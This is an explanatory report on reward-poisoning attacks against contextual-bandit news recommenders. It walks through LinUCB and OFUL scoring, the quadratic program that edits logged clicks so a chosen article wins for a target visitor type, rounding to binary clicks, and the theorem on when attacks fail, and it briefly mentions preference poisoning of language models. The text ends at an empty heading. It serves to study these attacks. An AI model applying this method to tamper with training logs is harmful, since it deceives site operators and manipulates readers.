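# Poisoning the Logged Data of a Contextual Bandit to Fix a Chosen Recommendation

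## What does a news recommender learn from its log of clicks?

A contextual bandit is a learning system that repeatedly chooses one item from a set, sees the result of that choice only, and uses it to choose better next time. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts can only find the best one by playing. "Contextual" means that the system gets a description of each case before it chooses, since the best choice may differ from case to case. Companies use contextual bandits to place advertisements and recommend products, and researchers have applied them to medical treatment. News is the standard example, largely because Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) worked out a now classic version for Yahoo's front page in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*.

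Many of these systems log their past choices and results and periodically retrain on the log. Data poisoning means deliberately altering such data before a system learns from it. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) showed that someone who changes the results in the log can pick which item a chosen kind of visitor will see next. The attack depends on what the log contains and what the system computes from it, both of which can be explained using a news site with K articles.

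### What the log contains

When someone opens the home page, the site describes that visitor with a list of d numbers, called the context and written x. Li and colleagues started with more than a thousand features per visitor, including gender, ten age bands, about 200 locations and about a thousand categories of past behavior on Yahoo. They compressed these to six numbers. Five measure how strongly the visitor belongs to each of five groups of people with similar tastes, and the sixth is always 1. Because this description is so short, many different people can have the same context.

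The K articles are called arms, a term from slot machines. The site shows one of them in its main position and records a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. An article's average reward is its click-through rate, so a system that maximizes reward also maximizes clicks. Researchers later used Yahoo's log of these visits to test attacks.

Each record in the log holds a context, the arm (the article shown) and the reward. It holds no reward for the other K − 1 articles, because the visitor could not click on them in that slot and the site cannot rerun the visit with a different article. A click on a sports article, for example, does not show whether the same person would have clicked on a political one. When a program is trained to label photographs, by contrast, the correct label shows whether any guess would have been right.

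*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose stories for the MSN home page. The system logged the context and the chosen article when it made each decision, and the click came in later, straight from the visitor's browser. It held each record open for a fixed time, ten minutes at MSN, and entered a 0 if no click had arrived by then, so a 0 does not prove that the visitor never clicked. Each record also had a fourth entry, the probability with which the system had picked that article, which lets analysts correct for some articles being shown far more than others.

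### Exploration and exploitation

Because of these missing rewards, a site may never correct an early misjudgment of an article. Suppose a new political article gets no clicks from its first three readers, while a sports article gets one. A site that always shows the article with the best record so far will drop the political article. However many visitors come after that, the log will gain no new evidence about the political article, because they will all see other articles.

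The site therefore has to divide its traffic between exploitation, which means showing the article that looks best on present evidence, and exploration, which means showing one that looks worse or has little data, to learn more. Exploration loses some clicks now but can gain more later.

The simplest method is to explore at random. Under a rule called epsilon-greedy, the site shows a random article to a fixed share of visitors and the apparent best article to the rest; MSN set the share at 33%. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che and McInerney, 2025), a paper with several authors from Netflix, reports that production systems often prefer random exploration because it is easy to run and works with any prediction model. Instead of exploring at random, an upper confidence bound (UCB) method computes the highest click rate that the data still make plausible for each article, then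 shows the article with the highest figure. An article can rank first because its click rate has been high or because there is too little data to rule out a high one.

### From clicks to an estimate

To predict clicks for a visitor whose exact context it may never have seen, the site needs a model. The usual one is linear:

r = xᵀθ_a + noise

Here r is the reward, and θ_a is article a's list of d weights, one for each number in the context. The term xᵀθ_a is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. The noise covers everything that the context leaves out. In this version every article has its own weights, so the site learns nothing about one article from clicks on another. Li and colleagues also built a hybrid in which articles share some weights. A straight-line model is a rough fit for an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, because its predictions can fall below 0 or rise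 above 1. But it is easy to compute, and Che and McInerney still use the same equation.

The site does not know θ_a and has to estimate it from the log, and the standard tool is ridge regression. Take the m_a records in which the site showed article a. Stack their contexts into a table X_a with m_a rows and d columns, and put their rewards in a column y_a. Ridge regression looks for the weights θ that make

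‖y_a − X_aθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²

as small as possible. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of the length of a list of numbers. The ordinary one is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, so that the list (3, 4) has norm 5. Other norms measure length differently: the 1-norm adds up the absolute values and gives 7 for the same list. The first term above is thus the total squared error of the predictions, and the second penalizes large weights. The operator picks the positive number λ, often 1, to set the strength of the penalty.

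This problem has an exact solution:

θ̂_a = V_a⁻¹X_aᵀy_a, with V_a = X_aᵀX_a + λI

The hat marks an estimate, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. X_aᵀy_a is the sum of the contexts of the visitors who clicked. V_a is a d-by-d matrix that summarizes which kinds of visitor have seen the article and how often, and it contains no rewards. Multiplying by its inverse, V_a⁻¹, is roughly like dividing clicks by showings. The λI term ensures that the inverse exists even for an article that nobody has seen.

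Suppose a site has two kinds of visitor, politics readers with context (1, 0) and sports readers with context (0, 1), and let λ = 1. The site has shown article A to 99 politics readers, 9 of whom clicked, and to 3 sports readers, none of whom did. Then V_A has 99 + 1 = 100 and 3 + 1 = 4 on its diagonal, and X_Aᵀy_A is (9, 0). The estimated weights are 9/100 = 0.09 and 0/4 = 0. The first is slightly below the raw click rate of 9/99 because of the penalty. One more click among those 99 readers would have raised the estimate to 0.10. In general, the estimate for any context is a weighted sum of the logged rewards, with weights that depend only on who saw the article.

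Ridge regression minimizes a quadratic function, one built from squares and products of pairs of unknowns, and lets the unknowns take any value. A quadratic program adds linear constraints, which require certain weighted sums of the unknowns to equal given numbers or stay on one side of them. For example, finding the u and v that minimize u² + v² when u + v must be at least 2 is a quadratic program, and its solution is u = v = 1. If the function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, a search can't get stuck in a second, shallower dip, and standard software solves the problem efficiently even with thousands of unknowns. Ma and colleagues write their attack as a problem of this kind.

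### The exploration bonus

A UCB system adds to each estimate a bonus for uncertainty. The score of article a for a visitor with context x is

xᵀθ̂_a + α_a‖x‖_{V_a⁻¹}, where ‖x‖_{V_a⁻¹} = √(xᵀV_a⁻¹x)

and the site shows the article with the highest score. The second term is the exploration bonus. It uses a weighted norm, in which the matrix V_a⁻¹ decides how much each direction of x counts toward its length. Every visitor who sees the article adds to V_a in the direction of that visitor's own context, and so shrinks V_a⁻¹ in that direction. The bonus is therefore small for people who resemble the article's past audience and large for people who do not. The factor α_a sets the size of the bonus overall.

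With α = 2.36 in the example, article A's bonus for a politics reader is 2.36/√100, or about 0.24, and its score is 0.33. For a sports reader the estimate is zero, so the score equals the bonus, 2.36/√4 = 1.18. The 99 showings to politics readers did not reduce this bonus because they hold no information about sports readers.

Another article, B, has been shown to 9,999 politics readers, and 1,200 of them clicked it. Its estimate for that group is 0.12, higher than A's 0.09, but its bonus is only 0.024, so its score is 0.14. A's score is still higher, so the next politics reader gets A. A's bonus shrinks with each showing. If A keeps getting clicks from about 9% of politics readers, its score drops below B's after a little over 1,900 showings.

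The bonus depends on the contexts in the log, the article each visitor saw, and constants the operator sets, but not on the rewards. If every click in the log became a non-click, all the estimates would change but the bonuses would not.

Two well-known algorithms differ in how they set α_a. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues built for Yahoo, uses one constant for all articles:

α = 1 + √(½ ln(2/δ))

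The operator chooses δ, the accepted probability that the true click rate lies outside the estimate plus or minus the bonus. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives α = 2.36, the value used in the example. Li and colleagues replayed logged Yahoo traffic and found that LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context. They also warned that the formula can make α larger than necessary and that tuning it may improve results. LinUCB is still used as a starting point. For example, *Kairos* (2026), a news recommender tested on data from the German news service Tagesschau, keeps the algorithm but replaces its method of updating the inverse matrix, which is prone to rounding errors.

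The formula for α assumes that the logged rewards are independent of one another once the contexts are given. A running bandit breaks that assumption, because the clicks it has already seen influence which article it shows next. In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, pointed out that Li and colleagues, among others, had overlooked this, and proved a bound that holds regardless. Their algorithm is OFUL, short for "optimism in the face of uncertainty, linear". In the per-article form that Ma and colleagues use, it sets

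α_a = σ√(2 ln(det(V_a)^{1/2} det(λI)^{−1/2} / δ)) + √λ·S

where σ measures how noisy the rewards are, S is an upper limit on the norm of θ_a, and det is the determinant, a single number that grows as V_a fills with data. So α_a differs between articles and rises with the number of showings, but slowly. With σ = ½ and S = 1 it is 2.73 for article A and, supposing that no sports reader has seen article B, 2.95 for B, which has about a hundred times as much data. Like LinUCB's constant, it ignores the rewards.

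### Why sites retrain in batches

In practice, sites collect records for a while and then update the system's estimates all at once, rather than after every visitor as in theory. One reason is speed, since the page has to load. The Microsoft system aimed to return each decision in about 10 milliseconds, and did so by using an already trained model while the learning ran elsewhere. Clicks also arrive late, so a record is incomplete until its waiting time has run out. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, also point to the work that surrounds an update, such as joining logs, privacy checks and human validation. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), industrial retraining can take hours or days from start to finish, and companies choose regular schedules because they are predictable.

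The interval between updates varies widely. Ma and colleagues consider a site that updates every few hours or at night, when few people visit, and Che and McInerney say real recommenders typically update daily. The news sites that have published their schedules updated more often. MSN deployed a new model every 5 minutes, and The New York Times retrained every 15, according to Coenen's 2019 talk *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*.

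In theory, waiting to update adds little to a system's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with a system that always knew the best choice. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed that OFUL keeps almost the same regret guarantee if it recomputes its choice only when the determinant of V has grown by a fixed factor, which happens on the order of log n times in n rounds. Algorithms published since 2021 need even fewer updates, on the order of log log T for T visitors, and Yu and Oh achieved this with less computation. With natural logarithms, log log T is 2.6 for a million visitors and 3.0 for a billion.

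Between updates the site follows a fixed policy. The estimates and bonuses don't change, so under a UCB rule every visitor with the same context gets the same article. Some designs, such as Yu and Oh's algorithms, keep counting who has seen what between updates, so their measure of uncertainty changes, but their estimates still stay fixed until the next batch of rewards arrives. A site that retrains once a night therefore spends the next day acting on the clicks that were in its log when it retrained.

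## How does an attacker compute the smallest change that fixes a recommendation?

When a site retrains its recommender every night, the day's clicks sit in a log for hours before they affect recommendations. Ma and colleagues imagine an attacker who breaks into the site's back end during that time and edits some of the logged rewards. After the site retrains as usual, it shows a particular article to readers from a particular political base the next day. They call this an offline attack because the attacker changes stored data without interfering with live visits.

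### What the attacker knows and may change

The attacker chooses a target context x*, the kind of visitor to reach, and a target arm a*, the item the attacker wants those visitors to see. The target can be any arm the system would not otherwise pick. One edit of the log determines the recommendation for every visit with that context until the next retraining.

Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, including settings such as λ and δ, and can read the whole log. The attacker can raise or lower any logged reward by any amount, but cannot change the contexts, the arms shown or the number of records. This restriction keeps the mathematics simple. An attacker who could also add or remove records would be stronger, but might have to search through combinations of records, which can take far more computation. It remains unclear whether anyone could get such complete access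 to a working recommender.

Earlier work on poisoning made similar assumptions. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a program that learns to sort cases into two classes, and assumed that the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and its training data. They admitted that knowing the data was generally unrealistic, but the assumption gave them a worst case, and they noted that a real attacker could use similar data instead. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, then described the attacker's problem more generally, as a trade-off between the size of the change to the training data and how far the trained model falls short of what the attacker wants. This is a "bilevel" problem, with one optimization inside another. The attacker looks for the best change,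 and for each candidate change the learner looks for the model that best fits the changed data. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data so that a learner arrives at a model picked in advance. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) treats poisoning as a special case in which the attacker is the teacher and the victim is the student. One of its examples shows why the attacker has to know the victim's algorithm. A teacher wants a program to learn the line y = 2x from a single point at x = 1. If the program uses ordinary least squares, the point (1, 2) is enough. If it uses ridge regression with λ = 1, the same point produces a slope of only 1, because the penalty pulls the estimate toward zero. To get a slope of exactly 2, the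 teacher has to know λ and supply (1, 4) instead.

The bandit attacker's job is easier than the general one for two reasons. First, ridge regression has an exact formula for its solution, so the attacker can write the retrained estimate directly in terms of the edited rewards, with no inner problem to solve. Second, the attacker can use any model in which the target arm has the highest score for x*, rather than having to produce an exact model.

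### The weak and the strong attack

Write Δ_a for the list of changes to arm a's rewards, with one number for each record. After the attack the site computes

θ̂_a = V_a⁻¹X_aᵀ(y_a + Δ_a)

Neither V_a nor the exploration bonuses change, so the attack works entirely through the estimates.

Ma and colleagues call x* weakly attacked if, after the change,

x*ᵀθ̂_{a*} + α_{a*}‖x*‖_{V_{a*}⁻¹} > x*ᵀθ̂_a + α_a‖x*‖_{V_a⁻¹} for every a ≠ a*

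In words, the target arm has the highest UCB score for the target context, so the site will show it.

A weak attack is enough for the attacker, but there is no smallest one. Suppose the target arm trails the leader by 0.5. Raising its score by 0.51 is enough, but so is 0.501 or any other amount above 0.5, so every change that works could be made slightly smaller. If ties were allowed, the smallest change would be exactly 0.5, but the site might then break the tie in favor of the other arm.

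The remedy is a margin ε, a positive number of the attacker's choosing. Under a strong attack,

x*ᵀθ̂_{a*} + α_{a*}‖x*‖_{V_{a*}⁻¹} ≥ ε + x*ᵀθ̂_a + α_a‖x*‖_{V_a⁻¹} for every a ≠ a*

so the target arm wins by at least ε. Every strong attack is also a weak one.

These inequalities are easy to handle because each estimate is a weighted sum of rewards, so both sides are linear in the changes. Each possible list of changes is a point in space, with "no change" at the origin, and each inequality holds on a flat boundary and everywhere to one side of it. The region where all of them hold is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and closed, meaning that it includes its edge. If such a region contains any points, exactly one of them is closest to the origin, and that point is the smallest change. Strict inequalities would exclude the edge, which is where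 the closest point would have been.

The margin can be tiny. Ma and colleagues set it to 0.001 in their main experiments. A larger margin would give the attacker some protection against small mistakes, such as a slightly wrong value for λ, but it would require a larger change.

### The quadratic program

To avoid detection, the attacker wants to change the log as little as possible. Ma and colleagues measure the change by the sum of its squares over the whole log, which gives the following problem:

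minimize Σ_a ‖Δ_a‖²

subject to x*ᵀθ̂_{a*} + α_{a*}‖x*‖_{V_{a*}⁻¹} ≥ ε + x*ᵀθ̂_a + α_a‖x*‖_{V_a⁻¹} for every a ≠ a*

where θ̂_a = V_a⁻¹X_aᵀ(y_a + Δ_a) for every a

The size of the attack is the Euclidean norm of the reward changes. Minimizing this norm gives the same solution as minimizing its square, the sum of the squared changes. That sum is a convex quadratic function and the constraints are linear, so the problem is a convex quadratic program, which is easy to solve. It has one unknown for each record and one constraint for each rival arm. A log with 8,000 records and 20 articles gives 8,000 unknowns and 19 constraints.

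Researchers have since applied the same program to related problems. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) formulated it for bandits that ignore context and proved that it always has a solution there. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) studied a version for systems whose choices also affect which situation comes next. They computed the attack in 0.13 seconds for a system with 100 situations and two choices in each, using a free software package on a laptop with 4 gigabytes of memory, so computing power is not much of an obstacle once the attacker has the data.

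An attacker who wants to fix the recommendation in several contexts can repeat the constraints for each one. The problem is still a quadratic program, but raising a reward changes the target arm's score by different amounts in different contexts.

### Solving the program by choosing one number

Ma and colleagues use a solver for the program, but its solution has a simple form when there is only one target context. The derivation below, which is not taken from their paper, first finds the smallest change that moves one arm's score by a given amount, and then finds how far each score should move.

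For each arm, define

p_a = X_aV_a⁻¹x*

The vector p_a has one entry for each record of arm a. Entry i is the amount the arm's score for x* goes up if record i's reward goes up by 1. Changing the rewards by Δ_a therefore changes the score by p_aᵀΔ_a, the sum of the changes, each multiplied by its entry in p_a.

Suppose the attacker wants to move the score by s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum p_aᵀΔ_a is never larger in size than ‖p_a‖ times ‖Δ_a‖. The norm of the change is therefore at least |s|/‖p_a‖. The attacker reaches this minimum by making the changes proportional to p_a:

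Δ_a = (s/‖p_a‖²)p_a

Records that matter more for the target context thus get larger changes. Ma and colleagues use a change of this form in one of their proofs, though not as the solution to the program. If p_a contains only zeros, changing the rewards does not affect the score, so some attacks are impossible.

A unit of score thus costs 1/‖p_a‖, and this price depends on how much relevant data the arm has. From the definition of V_a,

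‖p_a‖² = x*ᵀV_a⁻¹x* − λ‖V_a⁻¹x*‖²

The first term on the right is the square of the norm in the exploration bonus. The second is small once the arm has plenty of relevant data, so ‖p_a‖ and the bonus then shrink together. In the earlier news site example, one article had 99 showings to politics readers and another had 9,999. Moving the first article's score by 0.1 for those readers requires a change of norm about 1, while moving the second's by the same amount requires about 10. An article with a longer record needs a larger change to move its score up or down.

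Mei and Zhu had found a change of the same form for ordinary regression. Their data gave the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The data show a warming trend, and their attacker wanted to flatten the fitted line. The best attack shifted every year's figure a little when the change was measured by the squared norm, but altered only the last year's, by a large amount, when it was measured by the 1-norm. Similarly, the smallest change under the 1-norm that moves one arm's score in the bandit attack would fall entirely on the record with the largest number in p_a. Ma and colleagues note that their formulation works with any norm. The Euclidean norm spreads the change thinly over many records, which may or may not be the best way to hide it.

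It remains to decide which scores to move and how far. Let u_a be arm a's score for the target context before the attack, and let L be the target arm's score afterward. Once the attacker has chosen L, everything else follows. The target has to rise from u_{a*} to L. A rival above L − ε has to come down, and since every further step costs more, it should stop exactly at L − ε. A rival that is already at or below L − ε can stay where it is. The squared cost of the whole attack is then

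C(L) = (L − u_{a*})²/‖p_{a*}‖² + Σ (u_a + ε − L)²/‖p_a‖²

where the sum runs over the rivals that have to come down. The program with thousands of unknowns has become a search for one number.

A high L means a lot of work on the target arm and little on its rivals, and a low L means the opposite. C is bowl-shaped, so the best L is the point at which its slope is zero. That point is a weighted average of the target's old score u_{a*} and the values u_a + ε of the lowered rivals, in which each arm has weight 1/‖p_a‖². Arms that are expensive to move pull the level toward themselves. To find out which rivals belong in the average, start with the target and the highest-scoring rival. If the next rival's u_a + ε is still above the average, include it and average again. Stop when the next rival is low enough already. (If the target arm leads by ε from the start, there is nothing to do.)

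Ma and colleagues report the scores from one of their simulated trials, with five arms, a margin of 0.001 and arm 2 as the target:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 (target) | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.204 | 0.097 | 0.959 | 0.507 | 0.818 |
| After the attack | 0.204 | 0.605 | 0.604 | 0.507 | 0.604 |

This matches the predicted pattern, with L = 0.605. Arms 3 and 5 came down to exactly 0.604, and arms 1 and 4, which were already lower, did not move. If all three affected arms had needed the same amount of change to the logged data per unit of score, L would have been the average of their original scores, (0.097 + 0.960 + 0.819)/3 = 0.625. L is a little lower than that, so the target must have needed slightly more change per unit of score than its rivals, about 6% more if arms 3 and 5 needed equal amounts.

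Ma and colleagues plotted the changes to individual rewards. The attack on arms 3 and 5 lowered the rewards of visitors who resembled the target context and raised those of visitors very unlike it, while the pattern for arm 2 was the opposite. This also fits changes proportional to p_a, because a record's entry in p_a is positive when its context points roughly the same way as x* and negative when it points the other way.

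Banihashem and colleagues show a similar result for a system with one situation and seven possible choices. After the attack, two rival choices are tied exactly one margin below the target.

Statisticians have long known this calculation in another form. In *Testing Against Tree Ordered Alternatives in One-way ANOVA*, Halder, Mondal and Kumar (2025) compare several treatments with a control, such as a placebo, assuming that no treatment does worse than the control. One step is to find the set of average effects that satisfies this assumption and is closest to the measured averages by weighted least squares. With the signs reversed, the control corresponds to the target arm and the treatments to its rivals. Halder and colleagues solve this step with the Minimum Violator Algorithm, which they cite from a 1972 book.

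### An example with two articles

We can work through the whole attack by hand on a small, made-up log. The site has two new articles, A and B, and its usual two kinds of visitor, politics readers with context (1, 0) and sports readers with context (0, 1). It has shown each article nine times to each kind, so the log has 36 records. One of the nine politics readers who saw A clicked, compared with six of the nine who saw B. The attacker wants politics readers to see A.

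With λ = 1, each diagonal entry of V is 9 + 1 = 10 for both articles. For politics readers, A's estimate is 1/10 = 0.1 and B's is 6/10 = 0.6. Both articles have the same audience, so their bonuses are equal and the recommendation depends only on the estimates. B leads by 0.5, so with ε = 0.01 the attacker has to change the difference between the estimates by 0.51 in A's favor.

Each politics reader's record has the entry 1/10 in p, and each sports reader's has 0, so ‖p‖ = √9/10 = 0.3 for both articles. The two estimates are therefore equally hard to move, and the level is the plain average of 0.1 and 0.61, which is 0.355. A's estimate rises by 0.255 to 0.355, and B's falls by 0.255 to 0.345.

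To meet the margin, the attacker adds 0.283 to the reward of each of the nine politics readers who saw A and subtracts 0.283 from the reward of each of the nine who saw B. The attacker leaves the 18 sports readers' records unchanged. The norm of the change is 0.283 × √18, or 1.20, which is the smallest of any real-valued change that meets the margin.

### When rewards have to be clicks

Anyone who looked at that log would notice the attack at once, because a click log can contain only 0s and 1s. The one politics reader who clicked on A now has a reward of 1.283, the three who ignored B have rewards of −0.283, and the other 14 edited rewards are fractions.

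Ma and colleagues allow any real number as a reward in their basic model. When they turn to the Yahoo log, they first add the constraint that every edited reward must lie between 0 and 1:

0 ≤ y_{ai} + Δ_{ai} ≤ 1 for every record i of every arm a

This is a relaxation, because it allows any value from 0 to 1 when the true values must be exactly 0 or exactly 1. These constraints are also linear, so the problem is still a quadratic program. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies a different kind of attack and requires legal values from the start. The attacker can insert invented records, but only with rewards that the system could really have recorded.

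With the new constraint, each reward still moves in proportion to its number in p_a, but stops when it reaches 0 or 1. In the example, A's one click is already at 1 and B's three non-clicks are already at 0, so the attacker can only raise A's eight non-clicks and lower B's six clicks. Each of these 14 rewards contributes a tenth of its change to the balance of 0.51, so they must change by 5.1 in total, or 5.1/14 = 0.364 each. The norm of the change rises from 1.20 to 1.36. A's estimate ends at 0.391 and B's at 0.381.

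The rewards are now in the right range, but 14 of them are still fractions. Ma and colleagues choose a threshold c and change every edited reward above c to 1 (a click) and every other one to 0 (a non-click). The rounded log may no longer produce the target recommendation, so they try 10,000 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, discard those that fail, and keep the one that flips the fewest rewards from their original values. They now measure the size of the attack by the number of flipped rewards.

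In the example, the relaxed attack gives each of A's eight non-clicks a value of 0.364 and each of B's six clicks a value of 0.636. A threshold below 0.364 turns all eight non-clicks into clicks and leaves B alone, so A beats B by 0.9 to 0.6 after eight flips. A threshold between 0.364 and 0.636 restores the original log, so the attack fails. A threshold of at least 0.636 but less than 1 turns all six of B's clicks into non-clicks, and A wins by 0.1 to 0. The procedure therefore returns the attack with six flips.

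Six is also the true minimum. Each flip shifts the balance by 0.1, so five flips produce only a tie, and the sixth exceeds the margin. Any six useful flips work, such as adding three clicks to A and removing three from B. The attacker therefore has to falsify 6 of the 36 records, a change with a norm of √6, or about 2.45. This is twice the norm of the best real-valued change, but it alters only a third as many records.

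Rounding does not always find the minimum. Suppose three politics readers, rather than one, had clicked on A. B's lead would be 0.3, and four flips would be enough. But the relaxed attack again moves all of A's non-clicks to one value and all of B's clicks to another, and a threshold cannot separate records with equal values. Rounding therefore flips either all six non-clicks or all six clicks. Real logs contain such ties whenever many visitors share a context.

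Ma and colleagues use the relaxation because requiring exact zeros and ones makes the problem combinatorial, which in general makes it hard to solve. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who flips people's recorded preferences between pairs of answers to give a language model a chosen set of weights. Each flip pushes the training in a fixed direction, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose pushes add up to a given total in every dimension. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general.

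The bandit attack with one target context avoids this difficulty because only each arm's score for x* matters. The attacker can then find the fewest flips by sorting, a shortcut worked out here that Ma and colleagues do not use. The attacker lists the flips that raise the target arm's score and, for each rival, the flips that lower its score, with the most effective first in each list. The attacker then takes no flips from the target's list, then the first one, then the first two, and so on. At each step, the attacker counts how many flips each rival needs from the top of its own list to fall at least ε below the target, and adds these to the flips taken from the target's list. The smallest total is the true minimum. In the variant with three clicks on A, this method finds the four flips that rounding misses. It doesn't work with several target contexts, because a flip can be very effective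 for one context and useless for another.

Requiring rewards to be real clicks, either 0 or 1, can much more than double the norm of the attack. In the earlier example of the politics readers, one of the two older articles had 99 showings and 9 clicks, and the other had 9,999 showings and 1,200 clicks. The little-shown article leads by 0.33 to 0.14, mostly because of its large exploration bonus. Suppose the attacker wants the other article to win by 0.01. If rewards can take any value, the smallest change that achieves this has a norm of only 1.9. It lowers each of the little-shown article's 99 rewards by about 0.19 and barely changes the others, but it leaves 90 readers with a negative reward. If rewards must be 0 or 1, the attacker can only lower the little-shown article's estimate to zero by deleting its nine clicks, and its bonus still keeps its score at 0.24. The attacker must then add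 clicks to the other article, each of which raises its score by only 0.0001, so the attack needs about 1,030 flips in all.

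## When can no change to the rewards succeed?

Editing the logged rewards changes an arm's estimated reward but not its exploration bonus. When the log holds no information about the target context for either of two arms, the difference in their bonuses alone determines which scores higher, and no edit to the rewards can reverse the order.

Ma and colleagues proved that, if rewards can take any value, this is the only way a strong attack can fail. Write b_a for arm a's exploration bonus for the target context x*. Their Theorem 1 states that no strong attack can make the system choose a* for x* if and only if some rival arm a meets both of these conditions:

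(i) X_{a*}x* = 0 and X_ax* = 0

(ii) b_{a*} < ε + b_a

Condition (i) means that x* is orthogonal to every logged context of both arms, so the products of its entries with the matching entries of any such context sum to zero. On the site with politics readers (1, 0) and sports readers (0, 1), this means no reader of the target kind has seen either article. Condition (ii) means that the target arm's bonus does not exceed the rival arm's by the margin.

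### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses the vector p_a = X_aV_a⁻¹x*, whose entries give the effect of each of arm a's rewards on the arm's score for x*. The attacker cannot change that score when p_a = 0, which happens exactly when X_ax* = 0.

If X_ax* = 0, then V_ax* = λx* because V_a = X_aᵀX_a + λI, so V_a⁻¹x* = x*/λ and p_a = X_ax*/λ = 0. Conversely, if p_a = 0, then X_aᵀX_aV_a⁻¹x* = 0. Replacing X_aᵀX_a with V_a − λI gives x* = λV_a⁻¹x*, or V_ax* = λx*. Therefore X_aᵀX_ax* = 0. Multiplying by x*ᵀ gives ‖X_ax*‖² = 0, so X_ax* = 0.

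If a rival meets both conditions, its estimate and the target's are zero whatever the rewards are. Their scores then equal their bonuses, so no edit to the rewards can make the target beat that rival by the required margin.

Conversely, an attack exists if no rival meets both conditions. When the target arm has relevant data, so that p_{a*} is not zero, the attacker needs to change only the target's rewards. Adding k times p_{a*} to them raises the target's score by k‖p_{a*}‖², so a large enough k puts it above every rival's score.

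When the target has no relevant data, its score stays at b_{a*}, so the attacker can only change the rivals' scores. The attacker can lower the score of any rival with relevant data as far as necessary. A rival without relevant data stays at its bonus b_a, but it meets condition (i), so by assumption it fails condition (ii), and the target already beats it by ε. Each arm's rewards affect only its own estimate, so the attacker can lower every rival that has relevant data without changing the other scores. Ma and colleagues did not explicitly discuss the case where some rivals have relevant data and others have none. Neither did Ma's 2021 thesis, *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*, which repeats the theorem with essentially the same proof.

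The theorem applies even to a target arm that the bandit would not choose in any context. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) illustrates such an arm. All the weights that the data make plausible for it lie inside the convex hull of the other arms' plausible weights, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. The arm therefore never has the highest UCB score. It can still be a target because editing the rewards moves these regions.

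### An example with four arms

Under condition (i), V_a⁻¹x* = x*/λ for both arms, and the bonus simplifies to α_a‖x*‖/√λ. Condition (ii) then becomes

(α_{a*} − α_a)‖x*‖ < ε√λ

This form, derived here, shows a difference between the two algorithms. LinUCB uses the same α for every arm, so the left side is zero and the condition always holds. Any context orthogonal to both arms' records is immune, because the two arms get equal scores. Under OFUL, α_a rises with the amount of data on the arm. If the target has the larger α, its advantage grows with the norm of x*, and only contexts with a norm below ε√λ/(α_{a*} − α_a) are immune.

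Ma and colleagues drew the infeasible region, the set of immune contexts, for a small example with OFUL. The example has four arms, and each context is a list of three numbers, written here as (u, v, w). Arm 4 is the target. The parameters σ, S, λ and ε are all 1, and δ is 0.05. The log has one record for each arm. The table shows which contexts each rival arm makes immune. Its α values and lengths were calculated for this report from the formulas.

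| | Logged context | α | Contexts immune because of this arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.59 | (0, v, w) with norm below 5.83 |
| Arm 2 | (0, −1, 1) | 3.66 | (0, v, v) with norm below 10.6 |
| Arm 3 | (0, 2, 0) | 3.76 | (0, 0, w), without limit |
| Arm 4 (target) | (2, 0, 0) | 3.76 | |

Every immune context has u = 0, because the target's only record is (2, 0, 0) and the attacker can use it to promote the target for any visitor with a nonzero u. Arm 1's record points in the same direction, so arm 1 makes a whole disk of contexts immune. Arms 2 and 3 each make only a line of contexts immune, because each has a record that covers one direction in the u = 0 plane. Arm 2's line is finite because its α is lower than the target's. Arm 3's line is infinite because its α equals the target's, so the target never gains an advantage however large the context is.

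Adding a record with context (0, 0, 0.5) to arm 1 lets the attacker move arm 1's estimate for any context in which w is not zero, so the disk becomes a segment on the v axis. But the segment runs from −7.77 to 7.77, while the disk's radius was only 5.83.

The context (0, 7, 0) shows how this happens. Before the addition, the target's bonus for it was 26.3 and arm 1's was 25.1, a lead of 1.2, above the margin of 1. The new record holds no information about this visitor, but it raises the determinant of V_1 and with it α_1, from 3.59 to 3.63. Arm 1's bonus becomes 25.4 and the lead drops to 0.9, below the margin. Arms 2 and 3 both have relevant data for (0, 7, 0), so an attack on this context was possible before the extra record and is impossible after it. With LinUCB, α stays the same, so extra records can only remove contexts from the infeasible region.

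Ma and colleagues then add a record with context (0, 1, 0) to the target's data. Only contexts of the form (0, 0, w) are still orthogonal to all the target's records. Arms 1 and 2 both have data on w by now, so their regions shrink to the origin, which is always immune because every arm scores zero there. Arm 3 still has no data on w, but the target's α has risen to 3.88, which cuts arm 3's infinite line to a segment from −8.13 to 8.13.

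### Smaller margins and fuller logs

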